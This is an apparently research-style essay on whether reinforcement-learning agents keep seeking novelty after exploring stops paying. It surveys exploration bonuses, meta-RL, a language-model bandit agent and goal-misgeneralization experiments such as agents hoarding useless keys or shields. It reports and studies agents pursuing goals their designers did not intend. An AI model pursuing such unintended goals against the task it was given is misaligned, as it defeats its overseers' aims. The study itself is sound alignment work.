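Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, use an example in which an agent starts between two rooms with just enough steps to visit everything in both. If it knows only its current position, the best it can do is pick a room at random, tour it, return to the middle and pick again. With even odds, it tours the same room twice in half of its episodes and never sees the other. An agent that remembers its first tour always goes to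 the other room next. Averaged over many episodes, both agents split their visits evenly between the rooms. But Mutti and colleagues prove that, within a single episode, memory gives a strict advantage wherever the best memoryless policy has to choose at random. They also prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

Parisi and colleagues gave their policies a memory, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with 1,024 units, which passes a summary of past observations from one step to the next. They report no test of what it stored. They argue that a good exploration policy should keep some randomness so that it visits everything evenly, and their policy chose an action that does nothing 2.6 per cent of the time. That sounds more like the agent choosing rooms at random than the one that remembers its first tour, although a policy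 can use both randomness and memory.

Malegaonkar and colleagues compared five network designs with memory against one without, and the results suggest that having a memory does not guarantee that an agent can remember a route. In their invisible-path game, a wrong step sends the agent back to the start but the path stays the same, so the agent has to remember which tiles were safe. The E3B bonus raised the success rate of one recent design, GatedDeltaNet, from 17 to 63 per cent, but raised an LSTM's only from 14 to 17. The memoryless agent's rate fell from 6 per cent to almost zero. In another task, the agent only had to remember which of two objects it had seen near the start, and the same bonus raised the LSTM's success rate from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 98. So an LSTM trained this way could retain a single fact but not much of a route. The C-BET agents trained on different tasks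 with a different algorithm, so these results only give a reason to doubt how much they remembered. Malegaonkar and colleagues also measured task success and did not examine what the memories contained.

Wide coverage doesn't require memory either. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) train a policy that chooses its actions from the current state alone. In the simplest case, training takes the share of time the policy spends in each state, squares these shares, and minimises their sum. The sum is 1 for a policy that never leaves one state and 0.01 for a policy that divides its time evenly among 100. In a maze and in a row of connected rooms, the finished policy reached every state in roughly a tenth of the steps that exploring from scratch had taken. Judged by the rooms it visits, the policy looks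 like a keen explorer, but it cannot tell which states are new to it.

Pratticò and colleagues also ran several established exploration methods, including RND. Agents trained with these methods visited many regions over the course of training, but a policy saved at any one moment often kept to a single region. We would expect this if agents learn routes from a fading bonus.

An experimenter could test C-BET's memory by clearing the LSTM halfway through an episode. The agent should then return to rooms it has already seen if its policy tracks novelty, but behave much as before if it acts from habit. An agent with an explicit map would be even easier to examine. *Learning Exploration Policies for Navigation* (2019) describes an agent that builds a map as it moves and earns a reward for the area each observation adds. If the policy takes this map as input, an experimenter could mark an unvisited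 room as already seen and see whether the agent skips it.

### Training on a task afterwards

Parisi and colleagues went on to train their agents on tasks, but their method could not reveal whether a preference for exploring would survive. A policy network gives each action a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For task training the researchers added the scores of the exploration network, fᵢ, to those of a new network, fₑ:

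π = softmax(fᵢ + fₑ)

Only fₑ learned from the task reward, while the exploration network fᵢ stayed fixed. Suppose there are two actions, and fᵢ scores picking up a key 2 points higher than walking past it. While fₑ scores both actions equally, the agent picks up the key with probability 0.88. If picking up keys wastes time, fₑ might learn to score it 5 points lower than walking past, which reduces the probability to 0.05. Because fᵢ hasn't changed, removing fₑ would return the probability to 0.88.

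The researchers held fᵢ fixed so that the agent would not forget what it had found interesting, and they expected fₑ to gradually outweigh it as the agent received rewards. For tasks that conflict with exploring, they suggest shrinking fᵢ on a schedule. Either way, the agent explores less over time, but its training has not tested the preference itself.

*World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Ferrao and Cunha, 2025) applied the method to DreamerV3, which learns a model of its world and practises inside it. Ferrao and Cunha also kept the exploration network fixed. The agent first explored a MiniGrid world with a key and a door, then had to find a key and unlock a door in a similar world. It received almost no reward for the first 200,000 steps, then recovered and overtook the algorithm that Parisi and colleagues had used. If the agent still tended to explore, that might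 explain the slow start, and Ferrao and Cunha suspect that the behaviour C-BET promoted did not suit the task. But the task half of the agent also had to learn a world model from scratch, which may also have slowed it. They ran each transfer experiment only once, and they measured reward rather than exploration.

Pratticò and colleagues instead use the pretrained policy as a starting point for ordinary task learning, and report that it works better than the standard alternatives. This shows how useful the early exploration was, but not whether the agent kept exploring after it had found the goal, when it lost a point for every extra step.

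The runs that Parisi and colleagues did without resets come closest to testing what happens when the bonus is removed and training continues. In a world of plain connected rooms, the bonus shrank as training went on. The C-BET policy ended up choosing each of its seven actions between 13.6 and 16 per cent of the time, where pure chance would give 14.3. With resets, it walked forward 49 per cent of the time and operated doors 26 per cent. So no learned exploration was left once the bonus had gone. But the bonus may have faded too fast for the agents to learn any in the first place. Training also included a small constant incentive to act randomly, with no task reward to counter it.

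A task that penalizes exploring could be harsher. In one version of the invisible-path game, Malegaonkar and colleagues deducted 1/128 of the goal's reward for each step off the path. An agent that knows the path never incurs this penalty, so the best policy was the same as before. Without a novelty bonus, all six designs learned to stay on tiles they had found safe, and none reached the goal in 20 million steps. Adding a bonus during training restored most of the designs with memory to about their usual success rates, even when the bonus was only a third of the penalty. These agents had no earlier training in exploration. A pretrained explorer with all its weights free to change might also stop exploring, or it might keep exploring long enough to find the goal, after which exploring would be worth the penalty.

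## Agents that learn to explore from task reward alone

Some agents learn to explore without being rewarded for novelty. Their designers train them on many tasks and reward them only for doing those tasks, and the agents learn to explore first when they face a new one. If such an agent came to want novelty for its own sake, this would be a clear failure of inner alignment. But this training also gives the agent many chances to learn when exploring no longer increases its reward.

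### Learning how to learn

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes the method as two nested loops. The training program draws a task at random from a large collection, such as kitchens that differ in where the pots are. The agent then makes several attempts at the task, called episodes, which together make up a lifetime. The world returns to its starting state between episodes, but the agent keeps its memory. It also receives its last action and the resulting reward as inputs, so it can gather evidence about which task it is facing. After the last episode, the program clears the memory and draws another task.

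Within a lifetime (the inner loop) the weights can stay fixed, and only the contents of memory change. Across lifetimes (the outer loop) training adjusts the weights θ to maximise

J(θ) = E[G₁ + G₂ + … + G_H]

where G₁ to G_H are the returns from the H episodes on one task, and E is the average over tasks and chance. Designers sometimes leave the first few returns out of the sum. Beck and colleagues note that the agent then learns to take more risks in those episodes, since failing in them costs it nothing.

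Suppose a prize of 1 lies behind one of four doors and stays there for a lifetime of four episodes, in each of which the agent opens one door. An agent that always opens the same door earns 1 per lifetime on average. An agent that tries a new door each time until it finds the prize, then keeps returning to it, earns 2.5. Training on total reward per lifetime therefore favours trying new doors, even though opening a new door earns no bonus. It also favours stopping once the agent has found the prize, because opening one of the still-unfamiliar doors would forfeit that episode's prize. A lasting drive for novelty would reduce the agent's reward in most lifetimes, so training would tend to weaken it.

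*Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis, but Beck and colleagues found that most of the literature dates from after 2016. In 2016, papers by Duan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues introduced the version with a recurrent network, whose memory passes from one step to the next.

The agent still has to come across some reward during training, or it has nothing to learn from. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore distinguishes task-exploration, which the finished agent should do in a new task, from meta-exploration, the search during training for behaviour worth reinforcing. Designers don't care how much reward the agent loses during meta-exploration, and they may need to encourage this search separately.

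### How much exploring pays

The ideal agent for this objective explores only as far as the information pays, as *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020) notes.

Lange and Sprekeler calculated how far that is for a slot machine whose first arm always pays 0. The second arm pays random amounts around a mean μ, which differs from one lifetime to the next and is −1 on average. In a lifetime of T pulls, the agent should explore the second arm for the number of pulls n that maximises

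−n + E[(T − n) · μ · P(μ̂ > 0)]

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after those n pulls. The first term is the expected cost of exploring. The second is what the agent can expect to earn afterwards, when it stays with the second arm only if its estimate is positive.

In the simplest case, one pull reveals μ exactly. If μ has a standard deviation of 1, knowing it adds only 0.083 to the expected reward of each later pull, because the second arm is rarely better. The first pull loses 1 on average, so exploring increases total expected reward only in lifetimes of 14 pulls or more. The minimum lifetime is 4 pulls if the standard deviation is 2, and 237 if it is 0.5. If the rewards also vary from pull to pull, the agent needs several pulls to estimate μ, which makes exploring less worthwhile.

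Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks on many versions of this machine. To measure exploration, they counted pulls of the second arm on test machines where it was always the worse choice. The counts matched the theory's predictions. Networks trained where exploring isn't worthwhile always chose the first arm, even on machines where the second was better. Near the point where exploring becomes worthwhile, the outcome depended on chance. Of 1,000 networks that differed only in their starting point, some learned to explore and others never did, although exploring was the better strategy in theory.

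*VariBAD* (2019) reports a similar result in a small grid world with a hidden goal. Its agent performed almost as well as the theoretical ideal, and from the third attempt on it matched an agent that knew the goal's location from the start.

### A language model at the slot machine

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) asked what an agent needs in order to learn exploration from task reward. They proposed three conditions: tasks that repeat, memory that lasts across episodes, and training that gives weight to later rewards. They then removed each condition in turn.

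The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, trained by Q-learning. In this method, a network learns to estimate the return from each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. One set of tasks used slot machines with three arms, each of which paid out with a fixed but unknown probability. The other used Frozen Lake, a small grid with a goal and several holes, where reaching the goal in t steps earned a reward of 1/t. After each episode, the program replaced the machine or grid with probability 1/n, so a task lasted n episodes on average.

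They compared the agent with two standard methods on the slot machines. ε-greedy usually pulls the arm with the best record but occasionally picks one at random. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payout rate, draws a random value from each, and pulls the arm with the highest draw. If arm A has paid out on 6 of 10 pulls, arm B is untried, and every payout rate was equally likely at the start, B's draw is higher 42 per cent of the time. After three failures on B, this falls to 5 per cent. The method therefore tries uncertain arms often at first, and less often as evidence against them builds up.

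In the results below, 0 is the average score of random play and 1 is the score of an oracle that already knows the best choice.

| Average episodes per task | ε-greedy, slot machine | Thompson sampling, slot machine | Trained agent, slot machine | Trained agent, Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.499 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.354 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
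| 1 | −0.083 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

The trained agent beat Thompson sampling on the slot machines at every task length. Rentschler and Roberts expected this for long tasks, because Thompson sampling is designed for runs with no fixed end, and a method fitted to shorter runs can do better. When each task lasted one episode, the agent's score was 0.043 ± 0.130, which is no different from random play.

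Memory also mattered. The agent scored 0.704 on the slot machines with room for 1,024 tokens of past actions and rewards, 0.792 with 256 tokens, and 0.547 with 64, but −0.052 with 32. Rentschler and Roberts conclude from these results that exploration disappears without repeated tasks or without memory.

### When later episodes count for nothing

In the main runs, rewards in each later episode counted 0.9 times as much as those in the episode before. To remove the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts set this factor to 0, so that training ignored rewards after the current episode. On the slot machines, an episode is in effect a single pull, so the network learns only how much reward each arm is likely to give on that pull. This training provides no incentive to give up reward for information. Yet the researchers report that the agent still explored, with no appreciable drop in performance.

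They explain this with what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. A network of this kind should output each arm's expected payout. But earlier research suggests that the outputs of a transformer, the type used in language models, can vary almost at random with the details of a long input. If the estimates vary more when the agent has little evidence, choosing the arm with the highest estimate works much like Thompson sampling.

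Rentschler and Roberts present this mechanism as a hypothesis, and their evidence for it is weak. They ran the agent many times on the same machine, starting each run with a different record of random play in its memory. Its choices varied widely between runs at first and became more uniform as it gained experience. But an agent that always picked the arm with the best record so far would show the same pattern. It would choose different arms at first because its early records differed, and its choices would become more similar across runs as it gathered more evidence.

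On Frozen Lake, giving no weight to later episodes lowered the score from 0.670 to 0.408. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that returns over many steps are harder to estimate, so the scatter in the estimates no longer reflects what the agent has yet to learn. They think longer tasks need training that rewards the later benefits of information.

If the explanation is right, the worthless-information test is harder to interpret. Thompson sampling does not account for how many pulls remain. With arms A and B as above, an agent using it would choose the untried arm on the last pull 42 per cent of the time, giving up 0.083 of expected reward whenever it did. The agent would seem to give up reward for novelty, but its exploration would be a side effect of noisy estimates, without any preference for novelty or mistaken belief that the information will be useful. To distinguish this from a lasting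 drive to seek novelty, researchers could offer two arms about which the agent is equally uncertain, only one of which is unfamiliar. For example, the machine could have just reset the familiar arm's payout rate.

### Low reward is not the same as no exploration

Rentschler and Roberts measured exploration mainly through reward, reasoning that agents that explore find better strategies. This works for long tasks but not when a task lasts a single pull. Before that pull the agent knows nothing that distinguishes the three arms, so any way of choosing earns the same average reward as choosing at random. An agent would score about 0 whether or not it preferred unfamiliar arms. The same problem affects the result with 32 tokens of memory, since an agent that forgets what it found can't benefit from exploring, however much it explores. These scores show that exploration had no benefit under those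 conditions, but they don't show that the agents stopped exploring.

Another difficulty is that the researchers generated all the training data by choosing actions uniformly at random, so the agent never had to discover through its own choices that exploring leads to more reward. They also filled the agent's memory with random play before each test, and they don't specify whether this came from the machine being tested or from earlier ones. If it came from the machine being tested, the agent already had information about its arms without exploring, and could have done fairly well just by choosing the arm with the best record.

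The records of the agent's movements on Frozen Lake are more direct evidence. Over ten runs on one grid, it spent 9.1 per cent of its time in holes during the first three episodes but only 0.2 per cent from the eighth episode on, so it clearly used what it had learned. It spent 85 per cent of its time in the first three episodes on the starting square and the one below, and 73 per cent in the later episodes, although the researchers describe its early movement as broad. Running into walls accounts for some of this. The agent seems to have explored outward slowly over many episodes rather than surveying the grid first. In some runs it found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring, as an agent would if it explored only to find the goal.

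Each score in the table comes from an agent trained for that task length. Rentschler and Roberts do not report testing an agent trained on long tasks on tasks that last one episode. The experiment therefore shows when exploration is worth learning, but not whether an agent that has learned to explore stops when exploring becomes useless.

Their training would have made it hard to learn to stop exploring anyway. With n = 30, a task ends after each episode with probability 1/30, so the agent can always expect 29 more episodes on average, however many it has already played. If such an agent explored on a final pull, the obvious explanation would be that it could not tell the pull was final.

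### Lifetimes longer or shorter than in training

Lange and Sprekeler did change the length of the lifetime after training. They used a six-by-six grid with three goals. The smallest reward was always in the same place, while a medium one and a large one changed position between lifetimes and were harder to find. Reaching a goal sent the agent back to the start, so it could collect the same reward repeatedly. Agents trained on short lifetimes walked straight to the small reward every time. Those trained on longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those trained on still longer lifetimes searched for the large one. After finding the large reward, they kept returning to it by a shorter route, even though other squares remained unvisited.

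When the researchers tested these agents on lifetimes longer or shorter than those in training, the reward per step fell as the mismatch grew. They did not report how much of the loss came from exploring. An agent trained on long lifetimes might well explore too much in a short one, because it acts as if it had more time, but it could also lose reward by setting off for a distant goal and running out of steps.

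These agents nevertheless adjusted their behavior to the time remaining, which they received as a timestamp input. Near the end of a lifetime, when it was too late to reach a familiar but distant goal, they went for the small reward nearby. Neither option was new to them, so this is the kind of check that should come before a test of whether agents still seek worthless information. Lange and Sprekeler did not offer the agents an unexplored square at that point.

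Training on lifetimes of different lengths may prevent much of the problem. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent, AdA, this way in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA acts in simulated 3D worlds where it must work out hidden rules, such as which two objects combine to make a third. It had one to six attempts at each training task, and its inputs included information about the attempt and the time. On unfamiliar tasks, it tried different combinations until it found a solution, then carried out that solution more efficiently in later attempts. Its score rose with more attempts on over 80 per cent of the test tasks.

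With only one attempt, AdA did as well as a comparison agent that had trained solely on single attempts. If AdA had treated its only attempt as the first of six, or had given up much reward for novelty, it should have scored lower. This is the best evidence here that agents can learn exploration from task reward and still limit it when time is short. However, it doesn't test what AdA does when information is worthless, because an attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds and what AdA learns in the first few seconds can help it earn reward in the rest. A small preference for novelty might also lower the score too little to detect.

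### Exploring because only the best try counts

Another way to get exploration without a bonus is to change how training scores the agent's tries. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, propose an objective called ReMax, which scores a policy by the best of M tries instead of the average try. In their example, one of two arms pays 1 and the other pays 0, and there is a 75 per cent chance that the second arm is the good one. With a single try, the best policy always pulls the second arm and expects 0.75. If the agent pulls the second arm with probability p, the expected best of two tries is

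0.75[1 − (1 − p)²] + 0.25[1 − p²]

This is highest at p = 0.75, where it equals 0.81. Pulling the same arm twice can't improve on the first pull, so mixing arms helps. With five tries, the best p falls to 0.57.

If the policy for two tries gets only one, its expected reward is 0.625 instead of 0.75. Like Thompson sampling, it gives up reward on a last pull even though it doesn't value novelty. But its exploration does depend on uncertainty. If the agent knows that the second arm gives a reward of 1, the best policy is to pull that arm every time, whatever M is. ReMax exploration should therefore fade once there is nothing left to learn, but not simply because the tries are running out.

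Nishimori and colleagues tested ReMax on slot machines with ten arms over 1,000 pulls and found losses comparable to those of Thompson sampling. They also built it into PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and trained agents on Craftax, a large survival game. Without an exploration bonus, these agents reached 11.87 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 9.31 per cent for ordinary PPO. PPO with a bonus for acting unpredictably reached between 11.66 and 11.85 per cent, depending on the version, so ReMax roughly matched it.

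The researchers acknowledge that exploration in their game experiments looked more like random variation in actions than a directed search for information. In tests on simplified Atari games, they turned off the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action. This random exploration helps during training, and designers can remove it afterwards without retraining the agent. Meta-trained exploration is harder to remove because the policy itself has learned when to explore.

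### Recurrent networks and people

In *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues (2025) compared 31 people with 180 recurrent networks trained on task reward alone. Both played a slot machine with four arms whose payouts drifted over 300 pulls. Because of the drift, the payout of an arm that the player had not tried for a while became uncertain again. There were 30 networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 576 units. All trained on 50,000 games, and the researchers froze their weights before the test.

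To describe each player's strategy, they fitted a model in which an arm's attractiveness is

μ + Φσ + ρH

Here μ is the expected payout, σ is the uncertainty about it, and H measures how often the player has recently chosen the arm. Φ and ρ are numbers fitted to the player's choices. A positive Φ means the player favours uncertain arms, and a positive ρ means the player tends to repeat choices.

Only the largest networks had a Φ reliably above zero, averaging 0.80. At that value, 5 extra points of uncertainty about an arm's payout make it as attractive as 4 extra points of expected payout. These networks chose as if they received a bonus for uncertainty, although their training included none. The fitted bonus doesn't show that a network values uncertain arms for their own sake. The payouts kept changing, so checking uncertain arms was useful throughout the game, and across all the networks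 a higher Φ went with better results.

People had an average Φ of 1.48, but the statistical test was inconclusive about whether they differed from the largest networks. They differed much more clearly in how often they switched arms, with people switching on 29 per cent of pulls and the largest networks on 12.9 per cent, yet people did no better. People who switched more tended to do worse, as did those with a very high or very low Φ. Flimm and colleagues suggest that people may have been looking for patterns that weren't there, or that they may have been curious. Looking for patterns that weren't there is instrumental exploration based on a false belief, while curiosity could be a standing drive. Switching rates alone can't distinguish the two.

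The last few pulls would be more informative, but Flimm and colleagues fitted a single value of Φ to all 300 pulls, so a player who stopped checking uncertain arms near the end would look almost the same as one who kept checking them.

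## When a means becomes an end: the keys and chests experiment

An agent trained only on task reward may still learn to pursue something that was never rewarded, if that thing was useful throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment on this. The agents were rewarded only for opening chests, but they learned to collect keys, including keys they had no use for. The experiment did not test novelty-seeking, but exploring is also often a means to reward, so it might become an end in the same way.

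### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in conditions that differ from training, where the agent earns little reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". In the platform game CoinRun, for example, they always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent that got stuck or moved at random would have failed in a different way, by losing its ability to play.

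To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a fixed rule that links what the agent observes to an action, and η is how plausible each goal or device was beforehand. If the reward is low and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. The researchers calculated these sums only for a small grid world, using paths they scripted themselves. A path to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route.

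*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. To meet it, a system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting but fail to do it, and instead behave as if it were doing some other task well. The system doesn't need to represent a goal internally or want to pursue one.

### More keys than chests

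The agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it walks over. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents were neural networks without memory, trained for 200 million steps.

In the test mazes, the agents routinely went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. The agents earned much less reward than in the training mazes. Langosco and colleagues show this difference in reward as a curve and do not report how many surplus keys the agents collected.

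Training would have ruled out an agent that valued only keys, because it would never have opened a chest, but it could not rule out an agent that valued both keys and chests. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values only chests still needs all 3 keys. It and an agent that also values keys may collect them in a slightly different order, but both will open 3 chests. The difference between them becomes clear only when keys outnumber chests.

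Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because keys are a denser signal than chests. The agent needs a key to open each chest, so it encounters keys sooner and at least as often. With chests plentiful, picking up a key almost always led to reward soon afterwards. Their training method uses a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, and the policy learns from those estimates. If a chest is 10 steps away and the discount factor γ is 0.999, picking up the first key should raise the estimate by about 0.99. A critic that had learned "more keys, more reward" would raise it again for a fourth key in a maze with only three chests. The preference could plausibly have formed this way, but the researchers did not vary how dense the signal was, and they examined the critic only in CoinRun.

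Shah and colleagues found a similar result with shields. Their agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 when a monster caught it, and a shield destroyed the next monster that attacked. Agents trained in episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around. When run for 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. Their behaviour fell somewhere between always pursuing shields and pursuing them only when monsters were present. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps had experienced a world without monsters, and they hardly overcollected shields.

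### Training where the two goals come apart

The obvious remedy is to include mazes with surplus keys in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many such mazes are needed and whether training can find them automatically. They prove that if the intended and wrong goals call for different behavior in only a small share α of the training levels, an agent can pursue the wrong goal in every level and still be nearly optimal on average. With rewards between 0 and 1 and α at 0.001, pursuing the wrong goal lowers the average reward per level by at most 0.001. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best average reward may therefore never remove the wrong goal.

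Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose an alternative that uses regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. Suppose a maze has 10 keys and 3 chests, and the agent opens only 1 chest before time runs out. Ignoring discounting, its regret is 2. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, where it opens all 3 chests it can, its regret is 0. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to minimize that regret. An agent that pursues keys as a goal would therefore keep facing mazes with surplus keys. The researchers prove that an agent within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels, provided it can observe which level it is in.

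They rebuilt the keys and chests environment with these numbers of each. Agents given ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels still overcollected keys unless at least about 10 per cent of the training mazes had surplus keys. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had greatly reduced a similar problem by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of levels.

The best minimax-regret method, ACCEL, stores high-regret levels and makes edited copies of them. It was robust at every positive share tested, down to 1 maze in 100,000, but only when the researchers gave it the true best return for each maze. They calculated this by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests, which would be impossible in most real tasks. Without the true values, ACCEL used the highest return the agent had achieved in a maze as its estimate of the best possible, and it did worse than ordinary training.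 If the agent has never opened more than one chest in a maze with surplus keys, its estimated regret there is zero, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing that maze.

When no training maze had surplus keys, ACCEL could prevent the failure only if its edits could change the numbers of keys and chests. Designers don't have to know in advance which wrong goal the agent will learn, but the possible levels have to include some that expose it, and the reward has to be correct in those levels.

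### A crude rule or a goal

The agents might overcollect keys only because they follow a crude rule, such as "go to whatever looks like a key". They also tried to reach the keys in the inventory display, which they had already collected, and this supports that reading. But they found their way to keys through mazes they had never seen, so the rule can't be as simple as moving towards the nearest key on the screen. Langosco and colleagues don't claim that the agents contain an internal search process aimed at keys.

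Shah and colleagues would count even a crude rule as a goal if it collected keys competently. But a rule tied to the appearance of keys is closer to a habit than to an end, and it would be a poor model for a general drive to seek novelty. The agent-and-device calculation doesn't settle whether such a rule is a goal, because a device in the grid world reacts only to the type of square directly in front of it. Almost anything that can steer across a maze would therefore count as goal-directed.

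A better test would give the agent a new way to get keys. Suppose it has learned to use a lever to open chests, and a similar lever now releases keys. An agent with keys as a goal might use the lever, whereas one that follows a rule for walking to visible keys would not. Researchers could also vary how much the agent must give up to get keys, for example by moving the surplus keys further away while the chests are about to lock. An agent with a stable preference for keys should stop pursuing them when it would have to give up too much, and that threshold should be similar in different mazes. Researchers could also compare the agent's routes with those of two scripted agents, one planning the best route for keys and the other for chests.

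Looking inside the agent may not reveal a single goal either. In CoinRun, the policy and the critic learned different wrong goals from the same reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, but when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases and kept going right.

### From keys to novelty

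For an agent trained on task reward, an unfamiliar room is like a key, valuable only because it may lead to reward. The designers want the agent to seek novelty when doing so leads to reward, but it could learn to seek novelty regardless of reward. None of these experiments tests whether this happens, so extending the result from keys to novelty is an inference. That inference is more plausible under three conditions.

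The first is that new things nearly always paid in training, as keys did when chests were plentiful.

The second is that novelty was easy to detect, and easier to detect than whether exploring would lead to reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide some evidence that ease of detection matters. In one of their games, a mouse earned reward for reaching cheese, which usually sat on a dish. When they marked the dish in six layers of the mouse's input rather than one, ordinary training became much more likely to produce a mouse that went for the dish instead of the cheese. Keys are easy to detect because they always look the same, but an agent needs some record of past visits to recognise a new room.

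The third condition is that few training tasks penalized useless exploration, or that the penalty was small. Suppose 1 in 100 games on the two-arm machine from the first section allows a single pull and the rest allow ten. An agent that always tries the unknown arm first loses 0.2 in each single-pull game, or 0.002 per game on average, out of an expected total of about 6. Training might well stop before correcting such a small loss.

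The C-BET agents, which had no task, met the first and third conditions but probably not the second, because keys and doors were easier to detect than novelty. Even if the agents had learned to seek novelty as a goal, that would not have been goal misgeneralization, because their training rewarded novelty.

Agents that learn to explore from task reward alone match the keys experiment more closely, but their training often penalizes useless exploration, as with the prize behind one of four doors. Worlds that keep changing, such as the slot machine with drifting payouts, come closer to meeting all three conditions because exploring them rarely stops being useful.

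The nearest case to giving something up for worthless information comes from a language model. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a computer asking for the values of two unknowns and then working out a sum. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. It handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, so it wasn't simply copying the number of questions in the examples. Asking was useful in all ten examples, so none showed when not to ask. But the model learned the pattern from its prompt, without any reward, and a habit of asking first would explain its question without any preference for information.

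The same mechanism can also suppress exploration. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. It often trained alongside a bot that knew the order, so it could follow the bot instead of exploring. When the researchers replaced this bot with one that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its own rewards and would have done better by exploring.

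Researchers could test the inference directly by training agents with memory in buildings where unexplored rooms nearly always contain reward, then showing them through glass doors that the remaining rooms are empty. They could vary the share of training buildings with empty rooms, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of mazes with surplus keys. The account would be supported if agents entered the empty rooms even when this reduced their reward, and did so less often as that share rose.

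Minimax-regret training may be less effective against useless exploration than against surplus keys. Its full guarantee assumes that the agent can observe which level it is in, but exploring is useful when the agent doesn't know. Suppose a prize of 1 lies behind one of two identical doors and the agent may open only one. Whatever it does, its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. If useless exploration adds 0.2 to the agent's regret in some other level, removing it does not improve the worst case, so the objective gives the agent no incentive to stop. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point to a refined objective that keeps reducing regret in the other levels once the worst case can't be improved.

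## Reward functions that learn when to be curious

The agents in the keys experiment came to pursue something that their reward function never rewarded. A means can also become an end because the reward function rewards it directly. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used an automatic search to choose what to reward. The search tries many reward functions and keeps the one whose agents do best at the task. If exploring helps, the search may select a function that rewards exploring. Whether that function still rewards exploring when there is nothing left to find seems to depend on what information it can use and on the worlds in which the search tests it.

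### The optimal reward problem

The search has two levels. An agent starts its lifetime untrained and learns from a reward function r. At the end, the search adds up how much task reward the agent collected along the way. It repeats this for many worlds and many candidate functions, and selects

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

where h is the history of one lifetime, F(h) is its task score, and E is the average over worlds and chance. Singh and colleagues modelled the outer level on evolution and call F "fitness". In meta-reinforcement learning, the outer loop passes on trained weights. Here it passes on only the reward function, and every new agent has to learn its behaviour from scratch.

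The task reward is one of the candidates, so the best r can't do worse than it. The best r can do better because a reward for a useful intermediate step helps an agent learn that step sooner. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) notes that earlier researchers expected reward search to help when worlds vary or change, and when agents have short lifetimes.

### Fixed likings for water and boxes

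In the first experiment, a grid of 36 squares had food in one corner and water in another. The agent scored a point for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking scored nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The search compared 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a reward to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best function gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Every function that beat the best hunger-only function penalised thirst in this way, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Some functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agent ate too little.

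The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it then. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent 0.04 more reward when one box was half-open than when neither was. Agents with this reward function learned to open the boxes while they were empty, so they could start eating as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

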